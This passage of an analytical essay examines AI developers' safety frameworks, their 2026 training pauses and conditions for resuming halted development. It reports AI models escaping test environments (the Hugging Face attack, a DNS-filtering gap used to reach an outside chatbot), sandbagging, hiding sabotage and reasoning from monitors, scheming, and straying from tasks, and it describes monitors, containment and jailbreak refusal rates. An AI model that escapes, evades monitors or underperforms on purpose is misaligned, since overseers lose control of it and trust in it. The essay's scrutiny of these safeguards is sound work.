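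Anthropic blamed the change partly on the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such a trial ends. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, in which RAND described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

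Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. It kept a demanding standard as a description of what the industry should do, and dropped its promise to stop if it could not meet that standard by itself. Anthropic thus accepted the premise of the argument against building that it would probably fall short. It rejected the rule that a developer who falls short should not build, at least for a company acting alone.

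Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it mainly as a response to a collective action problem. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, less careful companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research. He did not expect governments to solve this problem with regulation soon. He also objected that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky also considers binding commitments unwise because companies make them before they know enough to choose them well.

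The point about incentives is good, but it counts equally against any policy that lets a company judge its own models. An outside assessor would not lose money by declaring that a threshold had been crossed. A single developer can make the same collective action argument against the rule in general, and the argument depends on whether Anthropic's continued presence makes its rivals safer. Karnofsky's reasons do not include evidence that the models were less dangerous than Anthropic had thought.

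Williams and Freund also found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. The company introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it still promises to keep them whatever its rivals do. It also now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

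Anthropic weakened its future obligations. For example, it no longer promises to protect its models from theft by state-level attackers. The old policy required the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher. Anthropic has dropped that requirement, and its new threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining commitments.

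### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on. He agrees that the company should not follow a bad policy merely because it once said it would, and he credits it for announcing the change before it had broken the old rule. But he thinks it should still lose some trust, because it gained support and goodwill from people who believed those promises.

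His best evidence is what Anthropic's employees told outsiders. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, once rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy said when Anthropic would pause, and insisted that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them even if they later wanted to change course. After the revision, Hubinger said he had meant that the policy set clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them.

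Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the exception for rivals was public. But that exception applied when another developer reached a threshold first and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Mowshowitz points out that the company is now willing to reach a threshold first. I think this makes the revision a broken promise in substance, even if a lawyer could defend every version of the text. A developer that keeps the right to revise its commitments gives others little reason to rely on them.

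Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, and that the new commitments "still have some heft" because outsiders can verify more of them. Habryka thought the old policy was so unworkable that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should never have published it. Williams and Freund took a similar view. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They preferred the last option, partly because a company relying on the exception would have a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

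Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would carry on almost regardless of risk. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period when doing so significantly hurt the company.

### OpenAI's rule for its most dangerous models

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a major revision in April 2025. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and it sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model with High capability would make existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards while developing it.

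In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's instruction for a Critical model is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified them in April 2025, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

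OpenAI's rule strictly requires a halt but leaves the conditions for restarting vague. Read literally, it lets the company resume once it has written down what the safeguards should be. Another passage adds that the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI doesn't give a number for how small the risk must be. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. A pause on gain-of-function research ended similarly, when officials adopted a procedure for approving projects.

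The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to reduce its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

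Those conditions are stricter than the ones in Anthropic's second version, which let the company act when a rival was about to pass a threshold. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The test of overall risk is also applied to one company at a time. Suppose a careless release has raised the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack from 1% to 5%, and four other companies then relax their safeguards, adding half a percentage point each. Each could call its own contribution too small to matter, although together they would have raised the chance to 7%.

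At the same time, OpenAI removed persuasion (the use of AI to manipulate people's views) from the framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules instead. OpenAI's separate governance framework, written to comply with Californian and European law, uses a much lower threshold for severe harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. In that document, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but again the company decides what is acceptable.

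### How OpenAI released a Critical model

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Some training and testing already met those requirements and continued. OpenAI took these steps although it had not formally classed Astra as Critical at that stage.

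It did so on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a secure operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after first saying that the model might be Critical.

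OpenAI does not seem to have changed the rule before classifying Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI wrote that day that it "will evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's announcement of Astra's classification still linked to the April 2025 revision. The company had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but it judged that Astra satisfied the existing one.

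Whether it satisfied the existing one depends on what "specified" means. OpenAI described its safeguards for Astra in public posts in August and September, and a lenient reader could accept those as the missing Critical standard. A stricter reader would expect a standard that applies to any Critical model and that OpenAI had set before judging Astra, because otherwise the company could define the standard to match the safeguards it already has.

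OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, with wider access for defensive work to follow. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop it. During development, OpenAI also tightened the isolation of Astra's training environments and encrypted saved copies of the model.

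The evidence showed that Astra was a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. The test gave the models a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

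A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Other layers are supposed to stop that attacker, but one of them had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. Even so, they make Astra's good behaviour in other tests weaker evidence of safety.

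In November OpenAI released another model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI told the system's maintainers about the critical flaws and proposed repairs, which is a real benefit of releasing such a model. But in practice a Critical rating now means tighter access and more monitoring, which is much less than most readers would expect of a rule to halt.

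Weak commitments to halt are common in the industry. In a December 2025 assessment of 12 developers' frameworks, the highest score for commitments to halt was 50%, and eight developers scored 25% or less. These scores measure written commitments, which can differ from what companies do. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment two months after the assessment and then, nine months later, announced that it had delayed training its next model.

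### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI announced in August that after the July attack on Hugging Face it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI said the changes had delayed research at great cost, and estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

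On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, another model reached the internet. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the model, which was in training, was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to ask an outside chatbot for help. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that the security upgrades made after the July attack had proved insufficient.

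OpenAI's conduct in the September incident can also be compared with its written procedure. In August, OpenAI had said that staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert from its monitors was false. In September, the monitors flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but Exame reports that the run continued for about another two and a half hours. An automatic stop had failed, which confused the staff. It is unclear from the reports whether this was a highest-priority alert, but if it was, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about two hours.

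OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days. It restarted on 1 October, after adding two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the model's route to the chatbot. It now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that the company had used AI agents to attack its own training environment, and that they found flaws in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and judged the protection good enough, but accepted that future models might find others.

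In late September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests. OpenAI had praised the original Astra for this quality a few weeks earlier, so a newer version of a model can be worse in a way that matters for safety. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, still gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company is holding back, and mentions safety cases among the company's new requirements.

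Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model without an incident prompting it to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The company had also suspended some training environments earlier in the year, a narrower measure than delaying a whole model.

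| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Stated reason for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; ended by 18 August | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and stricter alignment requirements |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The Hugging Face attack and signs of Astra's cyber ability | Ended on 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place |
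| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | 11 days; ended on 1 October | Two new barriers and training without live internet access |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its task | Still held back on 18 November | None yet |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | The company wanted better security and alignment first | At least six weeks; due to last until January at the earliest | None yet |

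These costs count against the view that companies never stop. Anthropic delayed its model partly to improve security against theft. It had weakened its promises on that security in February, so in November it acted more cautiously than its written policy required. Mowshowitz did not say how long an "extended" pause has to be, so it is unclear whether the delay refutes his prediction.

The pauses that have ended were short, however, and in each case the company expected engineering work to fix the problem. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days in total. None of these pauses shows what a company would do if it needed several years to meet its standard, or if nobody knew how to meet it. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it considered that situation and chose not to promise to stop.

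OpenAI's restarts also give some reason to doubt how companies decide they have done enough. In August it restarted its largest run because its new requirements were in place, and within a month a model had got past its defences. The August decision may still have been reasonable, since the September incident seems to have done little harm. But the company had judged its own work, and Exame notes that OpenAI had already admitted it should have responded sooner to earlier containment failures.

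### Which revisions followed the evidence

The main changes differ fairly clearly in whether the company's reason for them would still apply if it had no rivals, or no limits on what it could build. In the table, "looser" means a company would have to do less before building or releasing a model.

| Change | Direction | Main reason | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's second version widens the exception for rivals | Looser | A rival might pass a threshold without safeguards | Competition |
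| Anthropic's version 3.0 drops the pause commitment | Looser | Stopping alone could give less careful companies the lead | Competition |
| Version 3.0 turns security against state-level theft into an industry recommendation | Looser | One company may be unable to provide it at a bearable cost | Infeasibility and competition |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for weaker safeguards if a rival has none | Looser | A rival's release may already have raised the risk | Competition |
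| OpenAI's 2025 framework removes persuasion | Looser | Persuasion does not fit the definition of severe harm | Change of scope |
| OpenAI expands monitoring and isolation in August 2026 | Stricter | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber ability | New evidence |
| OpenAI ends live internet access during frontier training | Stricter | The escape on 20 September and later security tests | New evidence |

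The table omits Astra's release because OpenAI interpreted a vague rule in its own favour rather than revising it. Outsiders may find this harder to notice than a new version of a policy. Anthropic's complaint that tests are inconclusive would still hold without rivals, but it does not belong under new evidence either, because not knowing whether a model is dangerous is no reason to think it safer than before. Anthropic itself had responded to that uncertainty by adding safeguards.

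None of the looser rules in the table followed a discovery that a danger was smaller than the company had believed. Anthropic may have made one such change elsewhere in version 3.0, when it removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks. It gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest it may have come to think these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. In the recombinant DNA case, by contrast, scientists published the experiments that justified relaxing the rules, so outsiders could judge the evidence.

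A company can still be right to revise its safeguards because of competition if its rivals would otherwise build something worse. But it then has a strong reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, since it has said that competition prevents it from keeping the higher standard. Williams and Freund criticised Anthropic for pushing for such rules less than its own argument required. Amodei's calls for legislation in the autumn partly answer this criticism, although he made them after Anthropic had withdrawn the promise.

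## Conditions for resuming after a halt

A company that halts voluntarily can decide for itself when to resume, but a halt that binds many developers needs a written condition for resuming. To judge such a condition, it helps to ask whether developers could meet it, whether anyone could tell that they had, who decides, and what happens if nobody ever meets it.

### The conditions in writing

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months and said people should not develop powerful systems until "we are confident" that the effects will be good and that people can manage the risks. During the pause, AI labs and outside experts would write safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter doesn't define "we", so it is unclear whether development could resume if, after six months, the protocols satisfied the labs but most other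 people still lacked that confidence.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Pollsters could measure both if someone fixed the questions and the required majorities in advance. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. At most 62%, then, put that chance below 10%. If consensus meant that 90% of researchers did so, the share would have to rise by at least 28 percentage points.

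Scher and colleagues give two conditions for ending the halt they propose. In the abstract, they say it would last "until AI development can proceed without these risks", which include geopolitical instability and misuse as well as misalignment. Later they say it would last "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges". The halt might last much longer under the first condition, because an aligned superintelligence could still upset the balance of power between states.

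In *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI gives 20 years as the period in which it hopes people will learn how to build AI they can control. Anyone can tell when 20 years have passed, but the passage of time would not be evidence that people had learned how.

PauseAI would allow the largest training runs only if developers could guarantee their safety. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic called a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world "probably infeasible". It thought a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but did not say what the limit should be.

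BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue AI that improves itself without human direction "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must also depend on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI's condition for ordinary training is more detailed. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

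| Condition | Could developers meet it? | Could anyone tell? | Who decides? | If nobody meets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Perhaps, but hardly in six months | Only if someone defines "confident" | Unclear | Unclear after six months |
| 2025 Statement | Perhaps, with better methods | Yes, if someone fixes the majorities in advance | Scientists and the public | The prohibition stays |
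| Scher and colleagues | Perhaps in decades, but not even in principle if no risk may remain | Only with an agreed test of alignment | Presumably the council led by the United States and China | The halt continues |
| *A Narrow Path* | Yes, by waiting | Yes | Nobody needs to | Governments must choose again |
| PauseAI | Not in principle, if "guarantee" is literal | No | An international agency | A permanent ban |
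| OpenAI's training guidelines | Yes, by one developer | Mostly insiders | Senior OpenAI staff | The run should not continue |

The conditions that outsiders could check most easily, such as a date or a poll result, provide the least evidence that a system is safe, because they don't measure the risk. A solution to alignment would be much better evidence, but researchers don't agree on how to recognise one.

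### What OpenAI asks for before a training run

OpenAI published its guidelines while its most advanced training was on hold because a model had reached the internet. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and accepts that they will be harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, set out the main steps:

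1. Check what the training rewards. A model may learn to exploit loopholes that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Staff and AI agents should review the training data, study earlier runs and adjust the graders, which score the model's work, so that they penalise such tricks.
2. Measure alignment. Developers should run worst-case tests and track how often the model recognises that it is in a test, with thresholds that block the run. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because a model that earned rewards for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its real reasoning.
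3. Contain the model. Developers should use partly trained versions of frontier models to attack the test environment, after analysing whether this is safe, and repair whatever gaps they find. They should also attack every service the model could touch, and keep records of its actions in storage that nobody can alter.
4. Monitor the run. A live monitor should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs.
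5. Get approval. Staff should explain in advance how the run might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then have to approve it.

A run would therefore fail if the model crossed a blocking threshold, if a senior approver refused, or if a serious alert paused it and staff could not find a harmless explanation. But developers set the thresholds themselves. Mowshowitz also wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. If a model tries to escape 100 times and a barrier holds every time, the model has still failed the alignment requirement 100 times. A record that listed only successful escapes would omit all of these failures.

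Pausing a run also has to work in practice, and an automatic stop failed in September. OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This should help if somebody gives the order promptly.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. OpenAI says it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Mowshowitz thinks following the guidelines in full would be far better than present practice, but would still not provide a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries in particular about relying on lists of known risks. Coral, in Yudkowsky's dialogue, makes the same complaint about lists of patched failures.

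### The critique from safety engineering

Six months before OpenAI published its guidelines, Feakins and colleagues argued that AI researchers had borrowed the term "safety case" from other industries but left out much of the method. In those industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until they retire the system. AI developers mostly use safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe to release because they tested it and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines. Engineers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but they also trust the engine because of decisions they made throughout its design.

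The complaint is a little unfair to some of the work it criticizes. Buhl, Sett and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts design and training as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that this paper discusses earlier stages, but only briefly. OpenAI's guidelines partly answer the complaint because they apply during training, but they begin after pretraining, when the developer has already chosen the model's design and most of its data.

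Feakins and colleagues diagram a worked example. The top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two events shown below it could make the claim false. The model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could only pretend to share its developers' aims, which is called deceptive alignment. For each event, the developer must argue that it has controls during development, at deployment and after release, and must support each argument with test results or other data.

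Pretraining data contains dangerous information about weapons, and the dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of that information. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This method is imperfect, so the developer also trains the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. Some risk remains, and training on human feedback can also make a model flatter its users. A named person must either accept the remaining risks or pay for further work.

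For deception, they cite tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which similar training cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but a rate just under 1% could still mean almost 10,000 cases in a million tasks. The tests also count only the scheming that evaluators could detect. The diagram makes the weak support for the claim about deception easier to see, but it adds no evidence.

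Feakins and colleagues also recommend the rule from British safety law that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, a developer may stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They suggest it for AI because an existential catastrophe seems infinitely severe, so even a negligible probability of one would otherwise rule out deployment. But if nobody could practicably reduce a 6% risk of extinction, the rule alone would allow the developer to go ahead. British regulators avoid this result by also treating some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits. An AI safety case would need a similar upper limit.

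Long (2026), a doctoral student in the same University of York safety assurance community as Feakins and colleagues, doubts in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that the established methods will work for advanced AI at all. Engineers normally draw a boundary around the system, describe the conditions in which people will use it, and set aside deliberate attacks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face crossed the boundary of their test, operated in conditions nobody had planned for, and behaved like attackers. Long thinks that applying the methods to such systems raises unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent agents behave. If he is right, developers should still adopt the engineers' habits, but those habits would not be enough to justify ending a halt.

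### Too strict or too loose

A halt with a condition for resuming can become permanent without anyone choosing that. California's moratorium on new nuclear plants has continued by default for fifty years. If developers had a 5% chance each year of meeting the condition for resuming AI development, the halt would have a 36% chance of still being in force after 20 years and an 8% chance after 50. Officials also have a reason to keep waiting, because the public would blame them for approving a system that caused a disaster but might never notice the benefits they had delayed.

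A permanent halt might be the right policy, and PauseAI says it would want one if alignment proved impossible. But if a halt becomes permanent by default, nobody has to compare the losses it causes with the remaining risk, or explain to the people who bear those losses why it should continue.

If the condition for resuming is too loose, developers can in effect certify themselves. Under OpenAI's guidelines, all three people who approve a training run work for OpenAI. The company's Safety Advisory Group and board committee may also review its decisions, but neither is as independent as an outside regulator would be.

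Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality. They take the term from an inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people over Afghanistan in 2006. The inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, so they treated the work as paperwork. AI developers who expect to continue could easily make the same mistake.

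In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If outside auditors judged AI safety cases, they would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to agree, so dangerous work might continue "with a stamp of approval". He also thinks such a system could pause development for too long, but considers this a smaller problem.

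The voting rule alone can cause a review to block safe systems or approve dangerous ones. Suppose ten reviewers each make the right decision 90% of the time, independently. If all ten must approve, a safe system has only a 35% chance of passing. If one approval is enough, a dangerous system has a 65% chance of passing. If six must approve, a safe system nearly always passes and a dangerous one passes about once in 7,000 times. That last figure is too optimistic for AI, because a model that fooled the tests could mislead all ten reviewers at once. Repeated applications also weaken a review. A dangerous system with a 10% chance of passing each time would more likely than not pass at least once in seven attempts.

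### Reviewers, fixed conditions, stages and expiry dates

The obvious remedy for self-certification is to let someone else decide. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether any model has attempted it during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

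These questions would make a good basis for a resumption condition, because one clear case of attempted subversion would count as a failure. But OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent evidence. It may tell readers when these limits affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices but have less than the employee-level access Altman promised. A resumption condition would also need a reviewer with the power to block resumption and to publish.

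It is not clear who would approve a resumption. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the British government's AI Security Institute will help to develop good practice but is not seeking to impose requirements. OpenAI wants international technical standards, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the company does not intend them as a system for licensing or approving models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves its safeguards, although some commentators doubt that the lawsuit has merit.

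Governments could also set the condition for resuming before the halt begins, so that no company can tailor it to its own safeguards. Shared conditions would help careful companies too. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it had to pause training without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into rigid rules, because the value of a safety case lies in letting developers choose how to show that a particular system is safe. I think governments could meet both aims by setting the tolerable risk and choosing the decision-maker in advance, while letting developers choose the method and the evidence.

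Westover would slow AI development now by simpler means, while researchers work out how to assess risk. One such rule would bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. Auditors could check compliance without judging whether a model was safe. Acting now would also be more credible than promising to stop later, and would leave more time to negotiate with other countries.

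A staged restart would let developers test their safeguards at lower stakes. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then restored a more restricted way of running code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards with smaller-scale training and evaluations.

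Under a treaty, the stages might be larger. If training had stopped at 10²⁴ operations and the limit could triple at each stage, reaching 10²⁷ would take seven stages, or three and a half years with six months of study at each. Evaluators could publish their predictions of how the next model would behave, and a serious surprise would stop the process. Seven successes alone would be limited evidence, because the next stage would still have a 1 in 9 chance of failing under Littlewood and Strigini's formula. The evaluators would also need to understand why their predictions had come true.

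An expiry date can prevent a halt from becoming permanent by default, but only if something happens on that date. US officials, for example, missed their deadline for a new gain-of-function policy. If an AI halt ended automatically on its expiry date, companies could stockpile chips and wait, but if it continued automatically, the date would not force anyone to decide. A better rule might extend the halt for a few months at most while the responsible body voted in public on whether to keep, change or end it, using an independent report on the risk and the costs. A short extension would be easier to correct than a mistaken restart, though repeated extensions would again let the halt become permanent by default.

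### Evidence that only the withheld system can provide

Sometimes building a system may be the only way to find out how it behaves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model went through the company's existing tests, but employees who used it saw kinds of failure those tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and better monitoring, and restored limited access. If OpenAI had never let anyone use the model, it might not have known which tests to write.

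A resumption condition can be circular. If nobody may build a system without evidence of how it behaves, and only the system can provide that evidence, the halt cannot end. Biologists avoided this problem with recombinant DNA by studying weakened bacteria, but weaker AI models may not show the problems that matter in the halted system. Researchers can also train a model to deceive and see whether evaluators catch it, though the halted system might deceive in ways the researchers did not think to train.

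Strict penalties for bad results could make the evidence even harder to get. Westover points out that if misconduct in a test can stop a company's work, the company has a reason to avoid tests in which misconduct is likely, such as those for cyberattacks. A reviewer could reduce this incentive by choosing the tests itself and treating a missing result as a failure.

One way out of the circle is to let researchers build the system only for study, inside strong containment and with no permission to release it. The safety case for the experiment would have to show that the containment would hold even if the system were misaligned. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to attack the test environment with partly trained frontier models, which requires a similar judgement on a smaller scale because an attack that succeeded too well could itself cause an escape.

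Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is misaligned, a misaligned system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping, and an escape would be catastrophic. Building the system just to study it would carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe. A regulator who tolerated that much risk could allow the experiment. Under the stricter limit of 1.25 in a billion, the risk would be 80,000 times too high. The evidence needed to resume would have to come from theory or weaker models, or the halt would continue.
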